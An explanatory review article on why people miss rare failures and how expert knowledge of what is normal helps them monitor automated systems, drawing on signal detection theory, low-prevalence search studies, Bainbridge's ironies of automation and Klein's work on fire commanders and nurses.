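# Training people to recognise rare failures, and how a sense of what is typical helps them monitor automated systems

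## What does it mean to watch for something that almost never happens?

Some jobs consist largely of watching for an event that almost never happens. Radiologists look for cancer in screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women with no symptoms. Airport officers look for weapons in bags. The operator of a chemical plant that mostly runs itself watches for failures in the automatic controls, and a person who checks the answers of an AI system that is nearly always right watches for its rare mistakes.

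The prevalence of an event is the share of cases in which it is present, and it varies widely even among rare events. Three or four in every 1,000 North American women who attend breast screening are likely to have cancer, a prevalence of 0.3 to 0.4 per cent, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016), a review of research on how people read medical pictures. Guns at airports are far rarer. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers in the United States, intercepted 6,678 firearms among more than 904 million people in 2024 (TSA, 2025). A separate release about the Minneapolis–Saint Paul airport (TSA, 2025) gives the national rate as one firearm for every 135,383 travellers, which is less than a thousandth of one per cent.

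The gun figure counts only the guns that officers found, so the true prevalence is higher by an unknown amount. Clinics have the same problem because, as Wolfe points out, a woman whose cancer the radiologist missed may never come to the attention of anyone counting errors.

Rarity also makes the work hard to study. In a standard laboratory search task, the target appears on half or all of the trials. At the natural rate, a radiologist would have to read between 12,500 and 17,000 mammograms to see 50 cancers. Radiologists read thousands of cases a year, so that many would not fit in an experimental session. Much of the evidence on rare events therefore comes from volunteers without professional training, who search simpler pictures in which the target is uncommon but still far more common than a gun at an airport.

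### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each case has two possible truths and two possible verdicts, which makes four outcomes.

| | The person reports an event | The person reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The event is present** | Hit | Miss |
| **The event is absent** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real events that the person reports. The false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that the person wrongly reports as events. Most of the trouble with rare events arises because the hit rate is based on very few cases and the false alarm rate on very many.

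One watcher can have a higher hit rate than another because they are better at telling a tumour from harmless tissue, or because they are more willing to report one. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with such decisions, measures these separately. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell real events from normal cases, and the decision criterion is how much evidence they require before reporting. Relaxing the criterion produces more hits but also more false alarms, and tightening it reduces both. Only a gain in sensitivity brings more hits at the same rate of false alarms. A rise in trainees' hit rate therefore does not by itself show that a course has improved their ability to recognise real events, so their false alarms must be checked too.

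In the simplest version of the theory, the evidence from normal cases and the evidence from real events form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. A watcher with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate has a d′ of about 2.9.

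Wolfe warns that medical writers use "sensitivity" for the hit rate and "specificity" for the rate of correct rejections, while other papers on the same problem use "sensitivity" for a different quantity. It also matters what counts as a case, because a slide from a cervical cancer test can carry many thousands of cells. A reader may mark one abnormal cell correctly, overlook another and flag a healthy one on the same slide.

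### What rarity does to a good watcher's reports

Suppose the watcher just described, who catches 90% of failures and wrongly reports 5% of normal cases, checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are failures. The watcher catches 90 of the failures and raises 4,995 false alarms, which is 5% of the 99,900 normal cases. Of the 5,085 reports in total, 90 are real, or under 2%.

Nothing about the watcher is poor. If half of the 100,000 cases were failures, the same person with the same two rates would make 45,000 true reports and 2,500 false ones, and about 95% of the reports would be real. In general, with prevalence p,

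share of reports that are real = (p × hit rate) ÷ (p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

When p is tiny, the second term in the divisor is much larger than the first unless the false alarm rate is also tiny. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, this watcher's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, with no loss of hits, for half of the reports to be real.

An obvious response is to demand more evidence before reporting a failure. The next table shows the effect of doing this. Sensitivity stays at the same d′ of 2.9 in every row, and only the criterion changes.

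| False alarm rate | Hit rate | Failures caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 normal cases | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 73 | 999 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 43 | 100 | 30% |

In the last row, the reports are far more believable, but more than half of the failures are missed. Which row is best depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm. A missed bomb does far more harm than a needless bag search, which takes a few minutes. When targets become rare, people tend to move toward the lower rows of the table. This is part of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets as prevalence falls.

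Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance when failures are this rare. The watcher in the first row is right about roughly 95% of cases, but someone who never reported a failure would be right about 99.9% of them.

### Two meanings of "typical"

The research on how experts catch failures leans heavily on the idea of what is typical, and it uses the word in two ways.

The psychologist Gary Klein and others interviewed fire commanders about recent difficult fires and found that they seldom compared options. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein (1993) described how decision makers instead use learned patterns to recognise a situation as typical. According to Klein (2008), they then know which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do in such a case. If their expectations fail, they stop and reassess. Someone who monitors a system that nearly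 always works knows the pattern of normal operation best. A sense of the normal is this learned knowledge of how things look and change when nothing is wrong, and an anomaly is an observation that does not fit the expectations based on it.

The other use comes from research on categories. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is, and people recognise good examples faster. Clewley and Nixon (2020), in *Penguins, Birds, and Pilot Knowledge*, applied this idea to airline pilots. They asked pilots at a European short-haul carrier to rate written scenarios from 1 to 9 for how typical each was of its kind. Among fuel problems, the pilots rated a leak as much less typical (1.85) than a minor imbalance between the tanks (6.47). They were judging descriptions on a screen, so the ratings alone do not establish that a pilot would be slow to recognise a leak in flight.

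The two meanings of "typical" are easily confused. For a fire commander the "typical" situation is already an emergency, so Klein's word covers familiar kinds of trouble as well as the absence of trouble, and Clewley and Nixon cite his model in support of their own idea. But a person can have a good sense of what is normal without knowing much about failures, or the reverse. A pilot who knows exactly how fast the aircraft should burn fuel may see early on that the fuel predicted for landing keeps shrinking, and still not think of a leak, because leaks are poor examples of what the pilot understands by a fuel problem. A colleague who has studied leaks closely, but has little feel for normal consumption, might name the fault at once if someone pointed to the gauge, and never look at the gauge unprompted. More lessons about leaks would not give that colleague a sense of normal consumption.

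### Noticing, recognising and responding

Those two pilots fail at different steps. Noticing means becoming concerned that something is off. Recognising means working out what kind of failure it is. The person then has to respond by doing something that helps. In *Problem detection*, Klein, Pliske and colleagues (2004) insist that noticing a problem is different from identifying it, though they add that the two happen together in many cases.

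In one naval exercise, a cruiser's crew easily noticed an attack, but the commander misread what kind of attack it was. The crew expected a raid by about 40 aircraft, and radar picked up six, some 250 miles out. The commander took these for the leading flight and sent four aircraft to intercept them, but they were a feint. More than 30 others then came in from a different direction, and the crew found them too late to stop them at a safe range.

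In a second case, from a ward for newborn babies, a trainee nurse saw that a baby's temperature had dropped over four readings and turned up the heat in the incubator. Her instructor happened to walk past and saw at a glance that the baby's colour was off and its skin mottled. She checked the chart, saw that a heel prick made several minutes earlier was still bleeding, and fetched the doctor, who started antibiotics. The baby was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trainee had noticed the temperature drop and acted on it, but she thought the baby was only cold. Both stories come from interviews held after the event, and Klein and colleagues treat such interviews as a source of hypotheses because people may remember events as neater than they were.

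Recordings of radiologists' eye movements support the distinction more firmly. Researchers whose work Wolfe summarises sort missed abnormalities by where the radiologist looked and for how long. Sometimes the radiologist never looks at the abnormality, sometimes they look at it for less than about half a second, and sometimes they examine it at length but still don't report it. The three kinds of miss have traditionally been about equally common in images of bone, breast and lung. If that holds, teaching radiologists what tumours look like could help with the ones they look at and misjudge, but might do little for the third or so of missed tumours that they never look at.

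Responding to a fault is another separate skill. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on studies of industrial training to argue that simple pictures of a control panel are enough to teach operators to spot some faults, if the fault is visible in a steady display. This training is not enough to prepare them for unknown faults, or for choosing what to do once they have found a fault.

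### Bainbridge's ironies

In a short paper on automatic control in process plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explains why these skills are hardest to keep where they matter most. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. Automating the easy parts of the work makes the remaining difficult parts harder.

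Taking over manual control requires skill. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with few adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, and Bainbridge observes that an expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. Yet operators usually take over when something is wrong, and the plant then needs someone who is better than average.

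People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing, and those who controlled plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has just been called to the controls by an alarm has no such picture. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

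Bainbridge thought it no easier for the operator to just watch and call for help. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She also expected operators to check less once a machine had run well for a long time, a tendency that later researchers call complacency. Alarms can do some of the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. The operator must also know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes special training or special displays if the process changes over time. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Until then the readings look normal, so a sense of what is normal gives the operator little help.

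Her modest remedy is to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impossible, to give them practice on a simulator. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. She draws from this what she calls perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person. Her claim is tentative, and her argument rests on a fairly small number of studies.

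Bainbridge also considered deliberately making failures more common, to keep people paying attention when failures are otherwise too rare. She advised against doing this with the computer's own failures, because she thought operators would then stop trusting the computer.

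## Why do people miss rare events even when they are looking for them?

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for targets in pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of airport bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff report these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They write that the three researchers proposed that people end each search a little sooner after many correct "nothing here" answers, until they are searching for less time than it usually takes to find a target.

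A later model of search, by Wolfe and Michael Van Wert, adds another possible cause. Godwin, Hout and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, describe search in this model as a series of yes-or-no decisions. The searcher picks an object that resembles the target and decides whether it is the target. If not, they decide whether to go on to another object or stop and report nothing. Rarity can change both decisions. People may adopt a stricter criterion for calling an object the target, and so reject targets they have looked at. They may also stop sooner, before they reach a target.

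The stricter criterion is well documented. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between rare targets, present on 1% to 30% of trials, and targets present on about half. The criterion was stricter for rare targets by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and sensitivity did not reliably change. The direction of the shift is much less doubtful than its size. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified.

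### When missing most of the targets is the best policy

A strict criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. Take a watcher with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, and suppose that the evidence follows the two bell curves of equal width. The watcher's best policy is to report an event only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a real event as from a normal case, where

β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

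and p is the prevalence. If the watcher wants to make as few errors as possible, of whatever kind, the two costs are equal. At 50% prevalence β is then 1, the criterion lies midway between the two curves, and the watcher misses 16% of the events. At 1% prevalence β is 99. The criterion moves towards the strict side by ln(99) ÷ 2, or about 2.3 standard deviations, and the watcher misses 90% of the events.

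| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Share of events missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 16% | 16% |

Missing 90% of the events minimises this watcher's total errors. Among 10,000 cases with 100 real events, the watcher makes about 95 errors (90 misses and 5 false alarms). With the criterion left at the midpoint, the watcher would miss only 16 events but raise about 1,570 false alarms.

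In the last row of the table, a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms. This exactly offsets the rarity of the events, so β returns to 1 and the best criterion is neutral again. Some misses of rare events therefore result from what people are trying to minimise, and even a fully attentive person would make them. People do respond to payoffs. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a study of people looking for several targets at once, reports that rewards reduced the low-prevalence effect.

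This calculation describes an ideal watcher. Real searchers may not weigh the consequences of errors, or even choose their criterion deliberately. Fleck and Mitroff told volunteers to imagine an airport security task in which no dangerous item could be missed, but the volunteers still missed a far larger share of the rare targets than of the common ones. However, they faced no penalty for a miss and could finish sooner by answering quickly.

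### Failing to look, failing to recognise, and pressing the wrong key

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reviews eye-tracking experiments on visual search, in which people failed in both of the ways possible under the model. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and took longer to first look at the target. Even when they were looking at it, they were slower to identify it and more likely to reject it.

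Fleck and Mitroff suspected a simpler cause for many of the misses. Their 20 volunteers searched for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds, and half of the volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of the tools when a tool appeared in 50% of trials, 19% when one appeared in 10%, and 31% when one appeared in 2%. With the key, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. So in most of these misses, people had seen the tool but had pressed "absent" too quickly. The task encouraged quick answers because it had 1,400 trials and a tool such as a hammer is easy to recognise once seen. Most people answered in under three seconds. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so they doubted that hasty key presses could explain missed tumours.

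Haste does not fully explain why people miss rare events, even in the laboratory. Fleck and Mitroff found that people answered about a quarter of a second faster on the trials before a miss than on the trials before a hit. But they also acknowledge that in one experiment, penalties for fast answers slowed people down and the miss rate stayed fairly high.

Recent work has revived inattention as a partial explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a target on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the task or about something else. Those whose minds had wandered missed more targets, especially when targets were rare. In most of the statistical comparisons, knowing the prevalence added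 little once mind wandering was taken into account. However, Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering explains the whole effect.

Their own data support that caution. Mind wandering made people raise more false alarms and take longer to answer "absent". Rare targets have the opposite effect on both measures, so mind wandering cannot explain the stricter criterion or the faster answers. It may still explain many of the misses, particularly in a task as dull as searching for a T among Ls more than a thousand times.

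### Mammograms

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether rarity also affects professionals doing their ordinary work, who have years of practice and strong reasons to care. Over nine months, they slipped 100 known cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where the prevalence of cancer was 50%.

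The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The missed cancers were therefore visible to at least some trained readers.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, which complicates the comparison. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation, if anything, should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If the criterion were all that had changed, the equal-width model predicts that the clinic figure would have been about 10%. Part of the difference in missed cancers may therefore come from poorer discrimination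 in the clinic, though 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

Other medical studies have given weaker results. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change how well readers could separate diseased from healthy cases. When Gur's team reanalysed the data, they found that readers' confidence had shifted in a way that fits a change of criterion. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices. People will report an obvious target even when their criterion is strict, and the paper suggests that its task may have been too easy to reveal a rise.

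### Road hazards and moving displays

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed 16 licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second. The drivers reported whether each clip contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly, and learned after every answer whether they were right. They missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when only 4% of clips did. False alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%, while the drivers' ability to tell hazardous clips from safe ones stayed about the same. Each clip ended by itself, so the drivers probably didn't miss hazards because they stopped looking too soon. Hasty key presses also explain little of the effect in this task, because people in another of the experiments could change their answers and still missed 34.1% of the rare hazards, compared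 with 18.0% of the common ones.

At 4% prevalence, the drivers' average sensitivity was 2.53. By the formula for β, an observer with that sensitivity who was trying to make as few errors as possible would miss about half of the hazards. The drivers missed fewer, so they were somewhat more willing to report a hazard than that observer would be. Their criterion for reporting a hazard would still be much too strict on a real road, where failing to brake for a pedestrian is far worse than braking for nothing.

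Kosovicheva and colleagues also tested prevalences of 10% and 1%, at which people missed 36.6% and 56.9% of the hazards. The figure for 1% is rough because each participant saw only five hazards in that condition. Half of the participants first read a warning that people often miss rare events and that it was important to look for them, but it made no significant difference. This is what we would expect from the argument about penalties, because the warning changed neither the prevalence nor the penalty for a miss.

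These clips still came one at a time, each with its own question, whereas a lifeguard has to watch a continuous scene and decide when something has happened. To study that kind of monitoring, Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, had people watch 8 to 20 grey discs that kept fading and returning, and respond when a disc stayed faint for longer than usual. The low-prevalence effect appeared here too. However, the less common events had a probability of 0.25, against 0.75 for the common ones, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be for events as rare as drownings.

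### Kinds of target that almost never appear

Laboratory studies seldom use targets that appear in less than 1% of searches. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, instead used millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in bags. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

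These percentages are for particular items, not illegal items as a whole. One kind of target can be extremely rare even when targets in general are more common. Mitroff and Biggs cite architectural distortion, a sign of possible breast cancer that appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, about a tenth of the rate for cancer itself. The players also had less practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may partly explain their poor results.

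### Pilots who expect nothing to happen

Pilots have to watch for surprises while also flying the aircraft. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) combined 25 studies of realistic simulated flights in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft entering the runway or a warning light coming on. On average, the pilots missed 32% of these events.

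Wickens and colleagues compared unexpected events that were the first or only one in an experiment with those that followed an earlier one. Pilots missed 50% of the first or only events outside the window but 23% of the later ones, possibly because a single surprise is enough to change what a pilot expects. Inside the cockpit, pilots missed 41% of both kinds. This puzzled Wickens and colleagues, who suspected that the studies they were comparing differed in other ways.

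One such difference, the use of a "highway in the sky" display, also affects the figures for events outside the window. This display, which some of the simulators had, draws the planned route on the instrument panel as a path to fly along, and it tends to keep pilots looking inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 55% of first or only events outside the window with the display and 33% without it. The display was more common in the studies of first events, so part of the gap between 50% and 23% probably comes from where the pilots were looking. These misses differ from those of a baggage screener, who is looking at the picture that contains the target.

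### When a rare category grows

Rarity can also make people more willing to report a target. In a 2018 paper, Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from clearly purple to clearly blue, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. As the share from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call some of the ambiguous dots blue. People also widened their categories of threatening faces and unethical research proposals as clear cases became scarce. The researchers called this prevalence-induced concept change.

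In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the conflict to feedback. They repeated the task with the share of blue dots dropping from 50% to 10%, and each person did it both with and without being told after every answer whether it was right. Once blue was rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback, the usual low-prevalence effect, but more dots blue if they didn't. Sensitivity barely changed, so the criterion for calling a dot blue had become stricter with feedback and looser without it.

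Lyu and colleagues suggest that what people keep track of depends on whether they get feedback. People who get no feedback can notice only their own answers. When they notice that they are saying "not blue" more and more often, they suspect that they have become too strict, and they become less strict. People who get feedback can see their errors. When targets are rare, more of those errors are false alarms, because there are many more chances to make one, so people become stricter to avoid them. The order of the tasks also mattered in a second experiment, which used rounded and bumpy shapes. People who had done the feedback version first did not widen the category afterwards, apparently because they carried the stricter criterion over.

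Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found much the same when people searched for a T among Ls, with targets on 80% or 20% of trials. With feedback, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common. Without feedback, they missed about the same share at both prevalences, but raised more false alarms when targets were less common. In the road experiments, too, the difference in misses nearly disappeared without feedback after each answer (26.6% at 4% prevalence and 23.6% at 50%). Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every trial was associated with larger shifts towards a strict criterion.

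The effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and their volunteers still missed three times as many targets at 2% prevalence as at 50%. Dewis and colleagues gave none either. Radiologists don't usually learn at once whether a reading was right, yet they also missed more cancers in the clinic. They may hear about their false alarms more than their misses, because further tests show the error when a healthy woman is called back, whereas a missed cancer may not come to light for years, if ever. By the reasoning of Lyu and colleagues, this imbalance should make the criterion stricter, but none of these experiments tested that. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with feedback on every trial may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for jobs where people seldom hear how they did.

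### Rarity and time on watch

Bainbridge worried about the decline in attention over a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is easy to confuse with the low-prevalence effect because dull jobs tend to have both. With a vigilance decrement, a person catches fewer events late in a session than early on, but the low-prevalence effect can occur without that decline. Half of Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers did the rare-target trials at the beginning of a session of about 80 minutes, and half did them at the end. The order made no systematic difference, so tiredness is a poor explanation for the extra misses.

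The decline depends on the task. It appeared in early studies of radar monitoring, where signals were visible only briefly. Wolfe contrasts such tasks with screening, where the image stays until the reader moves on. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that mammogram readers mostly got better as a session went on. Possible reasons it gives include that mammograms are more varied than a radar screen, that the readers want to find disease, and that they can look for as long as they need. It also cites a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, who set their own pace too and showed only limited evidence of a decline. Someone watching a live display can't control the pace, and a lapse of a few seconds can make them miss the signal entirely.

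## How do experts notice that something is wrong?

Even an alert person can miss a failure when the evidence is in full view. The trainee nurse in the newborn ward had a chart showing four falling temperatures and didn't notice a problem, while her instructor could tell something was wrong from a glance at the baby. The usual explanation is that experts know what ought to happen next, so they notice when it doesn't.

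### Recognising a fire

That explanation draws heavily on Klein's work with fire commanders. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 challenging incidents. The researchers identified 156 points in these accounts at which the officer could have acted differently. At 127 of them, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the usual way. Officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of the points.

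Klein and his co-authors called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model, and a fire in a plastics factory shows how it works. The commander saw smoke coming from the front of the building and took it for a simple fire. Officers like him had fought so many fires that the separate memories had merged into a general pattern, or prototype, and he matched the scene to that rather than to one particular earlier fire. The match gave him a goal (get water onto the seat of the fire), an action (aim the hoses at the source of the smoke), a cue to watch (the colour of the smoke) and an expectation (the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the seat of the fire).

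It didn't, so the commander concluded that the fire was burning further inside. He sent a crew to the roof to let out heat and smoke, and they reported that it felt spongy. Since any roof can feel spongy to a beginner, he went up to check, and then ordered everyone off. By now he thought the fire was larger than he had assumed and probably right below them.

When there is time, a commander also tests an action by imagining it before giving the order. The leader of a rescue squad imagined lifting an injured driver out through the top of a wrecked car, including the angle of the lift and how to support the driver's back. He ran through it at least twice, found no problem and went ahead. If he had found one, he would have changed the plan or moved on to the next option that came to mind.

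People can notice that something has violated their expectations before they know why. Another officer in the 1988 study led his crew into a burning house, found what looked like the seat of the fire at the back and put water on it. The water had less effect than it should have. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was going on. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense" for his decision. Klein and colleagues inferred that his cue was the mismatch itself, because heat, noise and the effect of water did not go together as they had in the fires he knew.

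That inference is plausible, but the researchers drew it, not the officer. The case is also one of only three decision points, out of 156, at which a mismatch prompted the decision. The study therefore has very little evidence about how experts notice unfamiliar situations, though it has plenty about how they recognise familiar ones. Its coding also relied heavily on judgement. Officers seldom felt that they were choosing between options, so the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives, and nobody formally tested whether two coders would classify the same decision alike. In the study's favour, the interviewers first pressed each officer for signs of deliberate comparison and looked for other descriptions only when they found none. Three decades later, Clewley and Nixon (2019) wrote in *Understanding Pilot Response to Flight Safety Events Using Categorisation Theory* that there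 had still been little empirical development of the recognition part of the model.

### Frames, and explaining things away

The model explains what happens after an expectation fails, but a person first has to notice the failure. In their study of problem detection, Klein and colleagues address this with the data-frame account of sensemaking, a theory of how people work out what is going on. A frame is a person's current explanation of a situation. People build it from the data they have, and it then guides where they look and what they count as data. The trainee nurse took the falling temperature to mean that the baby was cold. She could probably have told mottled skin from healthy skin if asked, but she had no other explanation in mind that would have given her a reason to look at the baby's skin.

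Someone who knows what to expect can also learn from an event that doesn't happen. During the 1991 Gulf War, the commander of an American cruiser heard that Iraqi forces had fired an Exocet missile in his general direction. He prepared his crew, then noticed that no other ships nearby were sending messages about it, though they should have detected a real missile too. He concluded, correctly, that the report was probably wrong.

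When an observation doesn't fit their frame, people can question the frame, compare it with another or replace it. They can also keep the frame and explain the observation away, which is sometimes right. A nurse was looking after a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking, all of which suggested low blood sugar. A quick test put the sugar level between 45 and 90, above the critical limit of 45. She repeated the test several times and blamed the results on the test strips or her own technique. A laboratory test eventually put the level at 25, confirming that the baby's blood sugar was low.

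She was right to dismiss several reassuring results and keep her first idea, but operators in nuclear plants and steel mills have dismissed alarming readings in the same way and been wrong. Klein and colleagues cite research by De Keyser and Woods on such cases, which they call fixation. The operators' explanation was usually correct, or at least reasonable, at first, but they kept it as the evidence changed. The person who spotted the problem had often just entered the room. Klein and colleagues suspect that experts are more prone to fixation than beginners, because they know more ways to explain away an awkward reading.

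### Do small discrepancies add up?

In 1986 Cowan, a management researcher, proposed that people notice a problem when discrepancies between what they see and what they want accumulate past a threshold. Klein and colleagues object that this assumes people have already done the hardest part, which is recognising a reading as a discrepancy. In their subtler cases, only a person with the right experience did so. They also think that people compare what they see with what they expect, more than with what they want. For example, the silence of the other ships was a discrepancy only because the commander expected messages.

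Klein and colleagues also object to the idea that doubt adds up with each anomaly. Someone who has met several small anomalies without raising an alarm has probably been explaining them away, and each explanation may commit them more firmly to their frame. Their confidence would then hold steady or even grow until they suddenly gave the frame up. If so, conclusive evidence should have less effect on people who have already explained away a run of minor anomalies than on people who have not. An experiment could test this prediction, which Klein and colleagues offer as a question for future research.

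Their evidence only weakly supports their conclusion that none of their cases fitted Cowan's account. They drew on more than 1,000 incidents from earlier interviews and added eight new interviews with wildland firefighters and surgeons, but did not count how often each pattern occurred. They also concede that people sometimes noticed a problem after seeing several different anomalies, which is consistent with accumulation, although they think the anomalies mattered because they formed a pattern.

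One of Klein and colleagues' own cases can be read as showing either sudden reframing or a gradual build-up of evidence. A nurse saw fine tremors on one side of a very premature baby and told the nurse in charge that she thought they were seizures. The doctors disagreed. The next night, the tremors seemed stronger and more frequent, and the baby's oxygen level fell with each one. By the third night, the nurse had persuaded a doctor to order tests, which found a severe bleed. She had reframed the situation almost at once, as Klein and colleagues would expect, but the doctors seem to have needed the evidence to build up.

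### Why surprise makes reframing harder

Replacing a frame takes effort, and people often have to do it under stress. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, explain that a person whose frame no longer fits the situation may have to reason from general knowledge instead of following a practised routine. Stress interferes with that kind of reasoning, so the person may become confused or seize on a new frame that is also wrong.

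In their experiment, 20 airline pilots faced the same aerodynamic stall twice in a simulator. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to push the nose down. All the pilots had just practised the recovery procedure. One time, they knew that the stall would come when they passed a landmark. The other time, they expected an illusion of pitch, and the stall came while they were rating how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttles. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first. The pilots had significantly more difficulty following the procedure when they were surprised.

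The pilots' ratings and bodily responses confirmed that the surprise condition surprised them and, to a lesser extent, startled them. The condition also drew their eyes away from the instruments just as the stall began, so part of their difficulty may have come from looking late rather than from having the wrong frame. The experiment compares a surprising failure with an expected one but doesn't isolate the effect of stress on reframing. Landman and colleagues take that effect from earlier theory.

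### Picking out the change that matters

In *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*, Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) studied operators during normal running. They found that something in the plant was always changing. The operators' difficulty was deciding which of the many changes were worth pursuing, not detecting a faint abnormal sign against a quiet background.

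*Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), an earlier paper on the fieldwork, reports more than 200 hours of observing and interviewing 27 operators at two plants. Both were in Canada, according to *'Finishing the Interface Design'*, Roth's summary of a talk on the study. One had an older control room built almost entirely from hard-wired instruments, and the other had somewhat more computer technology, but operators had developed similar strategies in both. Equipment faults build up while a plant is running. Klein and colleagues, describing the study, report that these faults did not make the plant unsafe, but that crews could repair many of them only during a shutdown. The plant's normal state therefore included a changing set of broken parts, and an operator who didn't know which parts were broken could not read the panels properly.

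Operators removed or reduced noise from meaningless changes and made important readings stand out. They also used the control panels to get information the designers had not meant to provide, and to keep track of things they would otherwise have had to remember. Roth calls this "finishing the design". Monitoring in this way is problem solving, which is very different from the passive watching that psychologists usually study in the laboratory. The study describes these strategies but does not measure how many faults each one helps operators catch.

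A small calculation shows why knowledge of the plant should help against such a background. Suppose that a reading normally varies with a standard deviation of 4 units, and that a fault raises it by 4. For a newcomer who knows only the average reading, the fault is one standard deviation away from normal, so sensitivity (d′) is 1. An experienced operator knows that the reading rises when the plant's output rises and drops when a certain pump is out of service. Say that this knowledge predicts three-quarters of the variance. The standard deviation of what is left is then

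4 × √(1 − 0.75) = 2 units

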